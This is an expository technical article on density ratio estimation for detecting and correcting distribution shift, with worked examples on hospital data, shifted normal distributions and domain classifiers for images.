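# Density ratio estimation for detecting and correcting distribution shift

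## What the density ratio is and why it serves two purposes

Density ratio estimation is a branch of statistics that uses samples from two populations to estimate how many times more common each possible value x is in one population than in the other. Machine learning researchers use it mainly to deal with distribution shift, which occurs when a model is trained on one population and then used on another.

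Typically, a developer fits a model f to labelled training data, in which each input x is paired with a correct answer y. The developer later collects inputs from deployment, but these are unlabelled because labelling takes money or expert time. Testing the model on held-out training examples gives a fair estimate of its error rate on the training population, but its error rate in deployment is unknown. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies this setting, using the example of hospitals whose patients differ in demographic make-up although the same symptoms point to the same disease everywhere. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) mentions self-driving cars that were trained in good weather and must also drive in bad weather.

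Let p(x) be the density of the inputs in training and q(x) their density in deployment. A density describes how common inputs near x are; where inputs take only a few values, it is simply each value's share. The density ratio is

w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

so w(x) = 3 means that an input is three times as common in deployment as in training, and w(x) = 0.5 that it is half as common. The ratio also goes by the name importance weight, after importance sampling, an older technique for computing an average under one distribution from draws from another.

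### Covariate shift and label shift

The use of the ratio depends on what has changed. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes, but the distribution of labels given inputs stays the same: q(x) ≠ p(x), but q(y|x) = p(y|x). For example, the second hospital may see many more old people, but a patient of a given age with given symptoms is as likely to have the disease there as in the first. The whole difference between the two populations then comes from the inputs. *Density Ratio Permutation Tests with connections to distributional shifts* (Bordino and Berrett, 2025) expresses this by writing the ratio for inputs and labels together as a function of the inputs alone: q(x, y)/p(x, y) = w(x).

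Label shift is the reverse case, in which the distribution of labels changes but the distribution of inputs given labels stays the same: q(y) ≠ p(y), but q(x|y) = p(x|y). *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) calls it target shift. For example, suppose a clinic trains a flu classifier in July and uses it in January. In both months, 90% of patients with flu and 10% of patients without it have a fever, but flu accounts for 2% of visits in July and 20% in January. As a result, the share of feverish patients who have flu rises from about 16% in July to about 69% in January.

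Covariate shift and label shift are both assumptions, and unlabelled inputs from deployment cannot confirm either without further knowledge of where the data came from.

### Detecting a shift

If p and q are the same density, w(x) = 1 for every x, and if w(x) = 1 for every x, they are the same density. The departure of w from 1 therefore measures the shift. The plain average of w over the training population will not do as a measure: it equals ∫ w(x) p(x) dx = ∫ q(x) dx = 1 however different p and q are, as long as training covers every input that occurs in deployment. Squaring the departures first gets round this. The result is the Pearson divergence, which Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, use to compare distributions:

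½ ∫ (w(x) − 1)² p(x) dx

This is half the average squared departure from 1. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise.

With real data an estimate of w almost never comes out at 1 everywhere, even when nothing has shifted, because two finite samples from a single population always differ a little. A two-sample test checks whether the departure is larger than chance would produce. A common version works by shuffling. The tester computes some statistic that tends to be large when the samples differ, such as an estimate of the Pearson divergence, then pools the two samples, deals the examples at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes the statistic again. The tester repeats this H times. If p = q, the real split is just one more random split, and its statistic has no particular reason to stand out. The p-value (the letter has nothing to do with the density p) is

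(1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (1 + H)

If two of 99 shuffles match or exceed the real value, the p-value is 3/100 = 0.03. When there is no shift, a tester who reports one whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less will raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. Bordino and Berrett prove this guarantee for any statistic and any sample size. Their test checks more generally whether q is proportional to p times a given function, and it becomes the ordinary two-sample test when that function is constant.

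There is no such guarantee against missing a real shift, because the chance of missing one depends on the statistic, the sample sizes and the shift itself. A small p-value also doesn't mean that the shift is large. With a million examples on each side, a test can detect a shift whose density ratio stays between 0.98 and 1.02, even though a shift that small would barely change the model's error.

### Correcting for a shift

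The ratio also converts averages over the training population into averages over the deployment population. Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss, a number for how wrong the prediction f(x) is when the correct answer is y. For a classifier it can be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, in which case the average loss is the error rate. Under covariate shift,

average loss in deployment = ∫∫ ℓ(f(x), y) p(y|x) q(x) dy dx

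= ∫∫ w(x) ℓ(f(x), y) p(y|x) p(x) dy dx = average of w(x) ℓ(f(x), y) in training.

The first line replaces q(y|x) with p(y|x), which are equal by the assumption about labels. The second replaces q(x) with w(x) p(x). The final expression requires no labels from deployment.

Suppose, in the hospital example, that the input is only the patient's age group.

| Age group | p (training) | q (deployment) | w = q/p | Model's error rate | p × w × error rate |
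|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Middle-aged | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Older | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | | 0.19 |

The model errs on 11.5% of training patients (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30). In deployment it errs on 19%, because the older patients, on whom it does worst, make up half of the patients there but only a fifth in training. In the last column, the errors on training patients and the weights alone give the same 19%. The same three weights give a Pearson divergence of 0.315, well above zero, so a single estimate of w would serve both to detect the shift and to correct for it here.

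Since the identity holds for any fixed model, a developer can also use it to choose one. Importance-weighted training picks the model that minimizes

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

over the n training examples. Lu and colleagues note that this weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the deployment loss, and that its minimizer approaches the best model in the family for deployment as the data grow. On limited data the method is less comfortable. Kimura and Hino describe it as valid in theory but unstable in numerical experiments: a handful of large weights can dominate the sum, a loss of information that the effective sample size measures.

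Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed this weighting for covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). One intended use was in sample surveys, where the people observed differ from the whole population. Shimodaira multiplied each observation's log-likelihood (its contribution to an ordinary statistical fit) by a weight. If the model is well-specified, meaning that the model family contains the true relation between inputs and labels, predictions are best with no weighting. Otherwise, the best weight in large samples is the ratio w.

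Fitting a straight line to y = x² shows why. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and the deployment inputs evenly from 1 to 2. The best line has slope 2 for the training inputs and slope 3 for the deployment inputs. The density ratio is 0 for inputs below 1 and 2 for inputs above 1, so weighted training uses only the upper half of the data and gives a slope of 3. A quadratic curve, however, can recover y = x² from either population, so weighting only discards half of the examples, which makes the fit less accurate if the labels are noisy. For samples of moderate size, the best weights lie between equal weights and the full density ratio, and Shimodaira gave a criterion for choosing them.

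Weights still matter for a flexible model, because we have to choose how flexible to make it. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, point out that a model with too much flexibility has a huge variance. The usual way to choose is cross-validation, which scores each candidate model on held-back training examples. Under covariate shift, those scores are biased unless they are weighted too.

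### What correction needs and detection does not

Correction by w(x) works only if the distribution of labels given inputs stays the same. Suppose the disease takes a different form in older patients at the second hospital, and the model errs on 50% of them instead of 30%. The true deployment error is then 29%, but the weighted training average is still 19%, because the training data don't reflect the change. The flu classifier has the same problem. Feverish patients are about 2.2 times as common in January as in July, so the ratio of input densities is well away from 1 and a test can detect the shift. But giving every feverish July patient a weight of 2.2 leaves the share of them with flu at 16%, while the January share is 69%. Correcting this shift requires weights based on the labels, q(y)/p(y).

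Correction also requires that q put no mass where p has none. Suppose the training hospital saw no older patients, and its patients were 60% younger and 40% middle-aged. The weights for those groups are then 0.33 and 0.75. The weighted error is 4%, while the true deployment error is 19%, because weighting cannot account for a group with no training examples. Papers on the subject usually rule this out by assuming that p(x) is above zero everywhere. Even under that assumption, the weights can grow without limit. Liu and colleagues give the example of training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and deployment inputs with density −log x, so that w(x) = −log x, which goes to infinity as x approaches 0.

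Detection needs neither condition. A two-sample test on the inputs is valid whatever happens to the labels, but it cannot detect a change that affects only the labels given the inputs, since w is then 1 everywhere. Poor overlap, meaning that inputs common in deployment are rare or absent in training, makes detection easier. Bordino and Berrett remark that testing becomes easier when the two distributions cover different regions, since data will eventually turn up where only one of them could have produced it. At the hospital with no older patients in its training data, half of the deployment patients are older. Almost any sensible test would find that shift from a few dozen records, but no reweighting could correct it.

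### Why not estimate two densities and divide?

In practice, w has to be estimated from two samples of inputs. Estimating p from the training inputs and q from the deployment inputs, then dividing, usually works badly.

Part of the trouble is the division. Suppose p = 0.01 and q = 0.05 for some input, so that w = 5. An error of 0.005 in the estimate of q moves the weight to 4.5 or 5.5, but the same error in the estimate of p moves it to 3.3 or 10. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori make the general point in *Density Ratio Estimation* that dividing by an estimated quantity can magnify the error in it. The problem is made worse because the weights tend to be largest where p is small, and in those regions training examples are scarce and the estimate of p is poorest.

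Densities are also hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions, and estimating their ratio requires knowing less. Anyone who knows p and q can compute w, but w alone determines neither of them. In *A Density-ratio Framework for Statistical Data Processing*, Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues (2009) appeal to Vapnik's principle, which advises against solving a harder problem on the way to an easier one.

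In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues compared dividing two estimated densities with estimating the ratio directly. They drew 100 training inputs from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions and 1,000 deployment inputs from the same distribution shifted by 1 along the first axis. The true ratio depends only on the first coordinate, but a density estimator has to model all d. As d rose from 1 to 20, the error from dividing densities increased sharply, and the direct methods tended to do better when their settings were well chosen. The researchers then introduced covariate shift into nine benchmark datasets with 7 to 21 input dimensions and trained models using weights from each method. Relative to an average test error of 1.00 without weights, dividing densities gave 1.07 and fitting the ratio directly gave 0.94. Dividing densities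 did worse than using no weights on seven of the nine datasets. The gain from direct fitting is modest, and results varied a good deal between trials, though each figure is an average over 100 trials.

Estimating p and q separately and then dividing is sometimes the best method. Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama (2010), in *Theoretical Analysis of Density Ratio Estimation*, proved that when p and q are known to belong to the exponential family, a class of distributions that includes the bell curve, this method beats both training a classifier to tell the two samples apart and fitting the ratio directly. When that assumption fails, fitting the ratio directly is better than the other two methods. For images or text, nobody has an exact formula for p or q.

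## Case: two bell curves moved apart

Suppose the training inputs follow a standard normal distribution, p = N(0, 1), and the deployment inputs follow the same bell curve moved μ units to the right, q = N(μ, 1). We know both densities, so we can compute their ratio exactly, and any trouble with the weights comes from poor overlap alone. With real data, the estimate of the ratio can also fail.

The two densities are exp(−x²/2) and exp(−(x − μ)²/2), multiplied by the same constant. The constant cancels in the ratio, which leaves

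w(x) = exp(x²/2 − (x − μ)²/2) = exp(μx − μ²/2)

The weight equals 1 at x = μ/2, halfway between the two centres, and is multiplied by e^μ for each unit increase in x. At μ = 2, a training input at 0 has a weight of 0.14, one at 2 has 7.4, and one at 4 has 403. Only 13 or 14 of every 10,000 training inputs lie above 3, and they have to represent the roughly 16% of deployment inputs that do.

### How much of the sample survives weighting

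Write E_p for an average over the training population. E_p[w] is 1, as it is whenever training covers deployment. The average of w² is

E_p[w²] = ∫ exp(2μx − μ²) · exp(−x²/2)/√(2π) dx

= exp(μ²) ∫ exp(−(x − 2μ)²/2)/√(2π) dx = exp(μ²)

Completing the square gives the second line, where the integral is 1 because it is the area under a bell curve centred at 2μ. The variance of the weights is therefore exp(μ²) − 1.

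In a large sample of n training examples, the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is close to n·exp(−μ²), because Σw is close to n and Σw² is close to n·exp(μ²). The formula gives the number of values whose plain average would be as noisy as the weighted average of all n, assuming the values are independent with equal variance and the weights are fixed.

E_p[w²] also appears in two standard measures of the difference between distributions. The chi-square divergence is twice the Pearson divergence and equals the variance of the weights, E_p[w²] − 1. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of E_p[w²], which for the bell curves is simply μ². The effective share of the sample can then be written in three ways:

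share = 1/E_p[w²] = 1/(1 + chi-square divergence) = exp(−Rényi divergence of order 2)

In the hospital example, the Pearson divergence was 0.315, so the chi-square divergence was 0.63 and the effective share is 1/1.63, or 61%.

### How easy the shift is to detect

A domain classifier is a model trained to tell deployment inputs from training inputs. With equal numbers of each, the best possible rule labels x as deployment whenever w(x) > 1, which here means x > μ/2. This rule classifies a deployment input correctly with probability Φ(μ/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. By symmetry, the probability is the same for a training input, so the rule's overall accuracy is Φ(μ/2).

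Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn this accuracy into a two-sample test. They pool the two samples, train a classifier on one part and count its correct answers on the rest. If p = q, the count follows a binomial distribution with probability ½ of a correct answer, so a count too high for that distribution is evidence of a shift. They give an approximate formula for the test's power, the chance that it detects a real shift. Solving that formula for 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate gives the third column below, which assumes the best possible classifier.

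| μ | Best domain-classifier accuracy | Held-out examples needed to detect the shift | Effective size of 10,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 157 | 7,788 |
| 1 | 69% | 40 | 3,679 |
| 2 | 84% | 11 | 183 |
| 3 | 93% | 6 | 1 |

Detection gets easier down the table and correction gets harder. At μ = 0.5, a tester needs more than 150 held-out records to notice a shift that weighting can correct at the cost of about a fifth of the sample. At μ = 3, a handful of records is enough to notice the shift, but 10,000 training examples are nominally worth one. (The formula is rough for such small counts: an exact binomial calculation gives 13 and 8 in place of 11 and 6.)

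In practice, the tester must also train the classifier, which takes more data. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, studied two bell curves with the same known covariance in many dimensions. They found that a test based on a linear classifier's accuracy needs only a constant factor more data than the best possible test.

### Many small shifts add up

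If each input has d independent features and each feature moves by μ, the ratio is the product of the d one-feature ratios, so E_p[w²] becomes exp(dμ²) and the effective share becomes exp(−dμ²). The two centres are μ√d apart, so the best classifier's accuracy is Φ(μ√d/2).

With 1,000 features, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in each gives dμ² = 10. The best domain classifier is right 94% of the time. By the formula of Ramdas and colleagues, a linear classifier fitted to 1,000 examples from each side would reach about 93% accuracy. The effective share is 1 in 22,000, so 10,000 training examples are worth less than one deployment example.

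Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) ran this example in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, with training sets of a million points. The label depended only on the first feature, and they trained decision trees with the exact weights, but the error on deployment data still rose as they added features. Each extra feature made the weights more uneven. Weights based on the first feature alone would have kept an effective share of exp(−μ²) no matter how many others were added. They also proved that removing features can never lower the effective share in the population, though it can discard information that the model needs.

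The effective share can overstate the difficulty. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed that a weighted average needs roughly exp(K) examples to come close to its true value when log w varies little among deployment inputs compared with its average. Here K is that average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the bell curves, K = dμ²/2, half the exponent in E_p[w²]. With 100 features each moved by 0.5, exp(K) is about 270,000 and E_p[w²] is about 72 billion. However, *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) shows that if the weights must serve a broad class of functions, the sample must be of the order of the chi-square divergence. Both requirements grow exponentially with the number of shifted features.

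### When the deployment curve is wider

Moving a bell curve sideways always leaves the variance of the weights finite, but widening it may not. Let p = N(0, 1) and q = N(0, σ²). Then

w(x) = (1/σ) exp(x²(1 − 1/σ²)/2)

and w(x)² p(x) is proportional to exp(x²(½ − 1/σ²)). If σ² is below 2, the exponent is negative and E_p[w²] = 1/(σ√(2 − σ²)). At σ² = 1.5 the effective share is still 87%. If σ² is 2 or more, the exponent is zero or positive, the integral diverges, and the weights have infinite variance.

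At σ² = 2, the best domain classifier is right only 58% of the time, less often than for the smallest shift in the table. So although easy detection goes with hard correction for bell curves moved sideways, this doesn't hold in general, and low accuracy doesn't guarantee that the weights are usable.

Two shifts can also be equally easy to detect but differ greatly in how well weighting corrects them. If two bell curves have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 2, the best classifier tells them apart 66% of the time, whichever is the training population. When training is the wider curve, no weight exceeds 2 and the effective sample size is about two thirds of the actual one. When training is the narrower curve, the weights have infinite variance. Other detection statistics can mislead too. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath,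 2019) constructed two shifts and measured each with the maximum mean discrepancy, a common two-sample statistic. The discrepancy was smaller for the shift in which training missed part of the deployment region than for the one in which training covered all of it.

*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) describes what happens in a sample when the weights have infinite variance. In one example, the two curves have the same centre, but the training curve has standard deviation 1 and the deployment curve has standard deviation 10. The most extreme of n training inputs then lies about √(2 log n) from the centre, and its weight is of the order of n^0.99. With n = 10,000, that input's weight is about 900, while inputs near the centre have weights of 0.1, so a few extreme points determine which model the training selects.

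They also trained classifiers with exact weights on two-dimensional mixtures of bell curves. When the training curves were 0.75 times as wide as the deployment curves, the error fell fairly quickly as the sample grew. When they were 0.3 times as wide, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples. The variance of the weights becomes infinite when the ratio of widths falls to 1/√2, about 0.71, so it was finite in the first case and infinite in the second.

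### A guarantee for importance-weighted training

The simplest guarantees for weighted training require the weights to have a maximum, not just a finite variance. The weights for the shifted bell curves have no maximum, however small the shift. Cosma Shalizi's *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of μ = 0.05, where the two curves are almost identical but w(x) still goes to infinity as x increases. The enormous weights occur only where both densities are tiny, and E_p[w²] is just 1.0025.

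Cortes and colleagues proved a bound that needs only a finite E_p[w²]. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1, that a fixed function determines the labels, and that the exact weights are known and positive. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the family satisfies

deployment loss ≤ weighted training loss + 2^(5/4) · √E_p[w²] · [(k log(2en/k) + log(4/δ))/n]^(3/8)

The weighted training loss is the average that importance-weighted training minimizes, and everything after it is a margin for error. The shift widens this margin by the factor √E_p[w²], which equals 1 when p = q and exp(μ²/2) for the bell curves. The pseudo-dimension k measures how flexible the family of models is, and a more flexible family has more ways to fit the sample by chance. The chance of failure, δ, enters only through a logarithm, so requiring more confidence widens the margin only slightly. The margin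 shrinks as n grows, but with the power 3/8, slightly slower than the usual ½. The e inside the logarithm is the constant 2.718.

In the simplest case, k = 1, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.21 with no shift, 0.34 at μ = 1 and 1.5 at μ = 2. Since no loss exceeds 1, a margin of 1.5 guarantees nothing, and reducing it to 0.21 would take more than 200 times as many examples.

This upper bound will often be pessimistic, but its dependence on E_p[w²] is not just a product of the proof. Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower bound for weights that have a maximum. If the family includes a model that is always wrong, and the variance of the weights is large enough relative to their maximum, then with at least a small fixed probability some model's weighted loss differs from its true loss by at least √((E_p[w²] − 1)/(4n)).

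### What effective sample size leaves out

The formula for effective sample size uses only the weights. Developers usually want to estimate an average loss, and the noise in that estimate also depends on which inputs have high loss.

When μ = 2, the deployment curve is centred at 2, so a model A that errs exactly when x is below 1 and a model B that errs exactly when x is above 3 both have a deployment error rate of 15.9%. The effective size of 10,000 training examples is 183 for either model. Based on the exact variance of the weighted loss, however, the training set estimates model B's error rate only as precisely as 29 labelled deployment examples would, because model B's mistakes occur where training inputs are rare and weights exceed 50. For model A, the equivalent number is about 27,500. Model A's mistakes all occur where w is below 1, so a training sample contains more of them than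 a deployment sample of the same size, and the weighted training data give a more precise estimate than that deployment sample would.

*Robust Importance-Weighted Cross-Validation Under Sample Selection Bias* (Kouw, Krijthe and Loog, 2017) gives the general formula. Weighting changes the variance per example by the deployment average of ℓ²(w − 1), which is negative if the loss is concentrated where w < 1. The paper also reduces the noise with an adjustment based on the fact that exact weights average 1. If the weights in a sample average more than 1, the weighted loss is probably too high as well, so the adjustment subtracts a multiple of the excess. With the best multiple, the training set is worth 196 examples for model B instead of 29. In the paper's experiments, the adjustment made almost no difference on average, but it clearly helped in the 10% of datasets with the most variable weights.

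*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) shows that the usual formula's derivation relies on several approximations that often fail. Because the formula always gives a value between 1 and n, it cannot reflect infinite variance or cases like model A, where weighting beats direct sampling. The paper tests the formula by estimating the mean of one bell curve from weighted samples of another, with the two moved apart by up to 3. The formula overstates the true effective sample size throughout, and by more as the distance grows.

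The overstatement is worst when the sample is missing the important weights. At μ = 3, the largest contributions to E_p[w²] come from inputs near 2μ = 6. A standard normal variable exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws, so a sample of 10,000 will almost never contain such a value. The effective sample size computed from the sample will typically be a few dozen, although the population formula gives 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved a related result, that the variance estimated from the sample can fall below any chosen tolerance long before the weighted average is accurate.

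They suggest checking the largest weight's expected share of the total instead, with 0.01 as a possible threshold. For 10,000 inputs from the bell curves, that share is about 0.3% at μ = 1, a few percent at μ = 2 and well over 10% at μ = 3. They also show how the check can fail. In their example, training inputs are spread evenly over a million values, while deployment puts half its mass on one of those values and spreads the rest over the others. A training sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss that value. Every weight in the sample is then ½, the largest weight is 0.1% of the total, and the effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum, although half of the deployment population is missing. With exact weights, the developer could detect the problem because the weights average ½ instead of 1, but not after rescaling them to average 1, as is common.

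## Case: a domain classifier on image data

Unlike the bell curves, images have no known density, and even a 32 × 32 pixel colour photograph has 3,072 input values, which makes its density hard to estimate directly. A developer can still estimate the density ratio by training a domain classifier and using its output probabilities.

### From the classifier's odds to the weights

Pool n_p training inputs and n_q deployment inputs, and let c(x) be the probability that a pooled input with value x came from deployment. Near x, the pool holds training and deployment inputs in proportion to n_p·p(x) and n_q·q(x), so Bayes' rule gives

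c(x) = n_q·q(x) / (n_p·p(x) + n_q·q(x))

1 − c(x) = n_p·p(x) / (n_p·p(x) + n_q·q(x))

Dividing the first line by the second cancels the denominator and leaves c(x)/(1 − c(x)) = (n_q/n_p)·w(x), or

w(x) = (n_p/n_q) · c(x)/(1 − c(x))

Suppose there are 1,000 training inputs and 500 deployment inputs, and c(x) = 0.6. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so w(x) = (1,000/500) × 1.5 = 3. Counting gives the same answer. Of every ten pooled inputs near x, six come from the 500 deployment inputs and four from the 1,000 training inputs, and 6/500 is three times 4/1,000.

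With these sample sizes, an input that is equally common in both populations has c(x) = 1/3, not 1/2. Leaving out the factor n_p/n_q halves every weight. This doesn't change which model minimizes the weighted loss, but it halves the estimate of the deployment loss.

Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*, derived the identity in this form and noted that medical statisticians had used a similar formula for case-control studies in 1979. The identity holds for the true probability c(x). The logistic loss is one of a family of losses that recover the ratio. Training a classifier with it moves the outputs towards c(x), but how close they get depends on the classifier and the data.

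For the bell curves moved apart by μ, the log odds are μx plus a constant. Logistic regression fits a straight line to the log odds, so it has the right form. More generally, *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that logistic regression gives the right ratio when both densities belong to the same exponential family. The classifier still needs the right features. If the two curves have the same centre but different widths, the log odds depend on x², and the best straight line in x is flat. Logistic regression on x alone would give every input a weight of 1 and miss the shift.

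### The test with 400 images

The same classifier can be used for the two-sample test of Lopez-Paz and Oquab. Suppose a tester has 200 training images and 200 deployment images, trains the classifier on half of each group and tests it on the remaining 200 images. With no shift, the number of correct answers has a binomial distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation about 7. At the 5% level, the tester reports a shift if at least 113 answers are correct. A count of 120 has a p-value of about 0.003.

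This comparison with guessing assumes equal group sizes. With 1,000 training images and 500 deployment images, a classifier that always answers "training" is right 67% of the time without detecting anything. The tester can discard images until the groups are the same size, or apply the shuffling method described earlier, called a permutation test, to the held-out labels. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) runs this test with a half-and-half split and 60 to 80 shuffles. That is fairly few, since under the p-value formula given earlier, the smallest possible p-value after 60 shuffles is 1/61, or 0.016.

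Holding out more images makes the comparison with chance more precise but leaves fewer for training. Lopez-Paz and Oquab express the trade-off in their formula for power. For a 5% false-alarm rate it becomes

power ≈ Φ((ε√m − 0.82)/√(¼ − ε²))

where m is the number of held-out images and ε is the classifier's accuracy minus ½. A classifier that is right 60% of the time has 89% power with 200 held-out images but only 41% with 50. Holding out just 50 of the 400 images therefore pays only if the extra training raises accuracy to about 70%.

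Cross-fitting avoids part of this loss. The tester divides the data into several folds, trains the classifier on all but one, tests on that one, and repeats until every fold has served as the test set. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) finds that cross-fitting should give more power than a single split because each classifier learns from more data. However, controlling false alarms also requires the training procedure to be stable, so that changing a few examples changes the classifier only slightly.

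### Why weights need calibrated probabilities and tests do not

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 60% of the inputs with a score of 0.6 come from deployment. Many neural networks are overconfident. Suppose the bell curves are one unit apart, the two samples are of equal size, and a classifier outputs the square of the correct odds. Squaring keeps odds above 1 above 1 and odds below 1 below 1, so this classifier gives the same answers as one that outputs the correct odds. Its accuracy is still 69%, so the test result doesn't change.

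Squaring the weights w(x) = exp(x − ½) gives exp(2x − 1), which, after rescaling to average 1, is the density ratio for curves two units apart. The developer would then be correcting for twice the real shift, and the effective sample size of 10,000 training examples would fall from 3,679 to 183.

Errors in c matter most when c is close to 1. With 1,000 training and 500 deployment inputs, c = 0.98 gives a weight of 98 and c = 0.99 gives 198. *KMM-CP* (2026) lists sensitivity to calibration and highly variable weights under limited overlap as drawbacks of the classifier method. A developer can recalibrate on held-out data. If only 60% of the inputs that score about 0.9 come from deployment, 0.9 should become 0.6. But few training inputs have the high scores that produce the largest weights, so there are few examples to count when recalibrating those scores.

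Calibration is not sufficient either. A classifier that outputs 1/3 for every input is perfectly calibrated with those sample sizes, but it gives every training example a weight of 1.

A test can detect shift as long as the classifier tends to score deployment images higher than training images. Suppose it gives every training image a score of 0.1 and every deployment image a score of 0.4. It labels all of them "training", so its accuracy is 50% and the binomial test does not detect the shift, even though the scores separate the two groups perfectly. A test based on the ranking of the scores would detect it. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that a random deployment input scores higher than a random training input. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 in this example.

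Bansal, Chen and Scott (2025) studied two tests of this kind in *Conformal C2ST*. The first compares each deployment input's score with the scores of a fresh group of training inputs and records its rank. If p = q, the ranks are spread evenly, so an uneven spread is evidence of a shift. This test controls false alarms exactly at any sample size, whatever the classifier. The second test reuses a single group of training inputs and checks the average rank. It needs no more data than the ordinary accuracy test, but it controls false alarms only approximately, in large samples.

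They then damaged classifiers on purpose by mixing a trained network's parameters with those of a random one. One experiment used 16 × 16 galaxy images to test whether a generative model's samples came from the correct distribution. The model was badly biased, so a good test should have rejected it every time.

| Share of random parameters | Accuracy test | Rank test, one shared group | Rank test, fresh groups of 50 |
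|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 74% | 86% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 30% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 6% | 16% | 2% |

Each figure comes from 50 repetitions, so differences of about ten points may be chance, but the gap at 0.8 is too large to be chance. The rank tests also beat the accuracy test at telling clean photographs from blurred, swirled or noisy ones in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The rank tests work with poor classifiers because they use only the order of the scores, whereas computing weights also requires their size.

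### Why both need held-out data

A large network can memorize which dataset each of 400 training images came from. Its accuracy on those images is then 100% even if nothing has shifted, so a binomial test on them would indicate a shift every time. A permutation test that retrains the network on each set of shuffled labels would still control the false alarm rate, but it could not detect a real shift, because the network would also reach 100% accuracy after every shuffle by memorizing the new labels.

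Memorization also ruins the weights. The network gives each training image a probability close to 0 of coming from deployment, perhaps 0.0001 for one and 0.01 for another. With 1,000 training and 500 deployment images, the weights are 0.0002 and 0.02. Rescaling the weights to average 1 hides how small they were, but the second image still counts a hundred times as much as the first for no good reason.

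The remedy is to compute each example's weight with a classifier that was not trained on that example. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) does this fold by fold. The factor n_p/n_q in each fold must use the numbers of examples that trained that fold's classifier. With five equal folds, these numbers are 800 and 400, so the factor is still 2, but uneven folds would change it.

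### How well domain classifiers detected shifts in images

The best-known comparison on images is now several years old. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and altered the test images in ten ways:

- random noise at three strengths
- rotation, displacement and zoom at three strengths
- adversarial changes, which are small alterations chosen to make a model err
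- removal of images from one class
- that removal combined with medium rotation, displacement and zoom
- images of only one class, with the same medium changes

They also set the share of affected images to 10%, 50% or 100% where applicable. They gave each detector between 10 and 10,000 deployment images and repeated every experiment on five random splits.

The domain classifier was a ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on half of the data. A binomial test compared its accuracy on the other half with chance. The main alternative tested for changes in the output probabilities of the label classifier, the model already trained to recognize the digits or objects. A simpler baseline tested each pixel value separately. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected at the 5% level.

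| Deployment images | Domain classifier | Label classifier's outputs | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 19% | 3% |
| 100 | 21% | 47% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 70% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 79% | 72% |

The domain classifier is trained from scratch. With 100 deployment images, it has 50 to learn from and 50 for the test, whereas the label classifier has already learned useful features from at least 40,000 labelled images. More data narrowed the gap, but even at 10,000 images the domain classifier was behind the pixel tests. The test may also have contributed, since it used the classifier's accuracy rather than its ranking of the images.

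These averages include shifts that hardly change the images. The best detector found the weakest noise only 10% of the time with 10,000 images, so a score well below 100% is not necessarily a failure.

Domain classifiers are still used for monitoring. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes one used in screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, where it detects changes in image quality and in patients' demographics and other illnesses.

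### Most of these shifts could not have been corrected

Rabanser and colleagues studied only detection, but the odds identity shows that weighting can fail to correct a shift that a classifier can detect. Suppose 10% of deployment images have heavy noise and no training image looks like them. On clean images q(x) = 0.9·p(x), so every training example has a weight of 0.9. Multiplying every loss by the same number doesn't change which model is best, so weighted training gives the same model as ordinary training. The best domain classifier, however, assigns noisy images to deployment and clean ones to training, so with equal group sizes it is right 55% of the time. By the power formula, about 620 held-out images are enough to detect the shift with 80% power.

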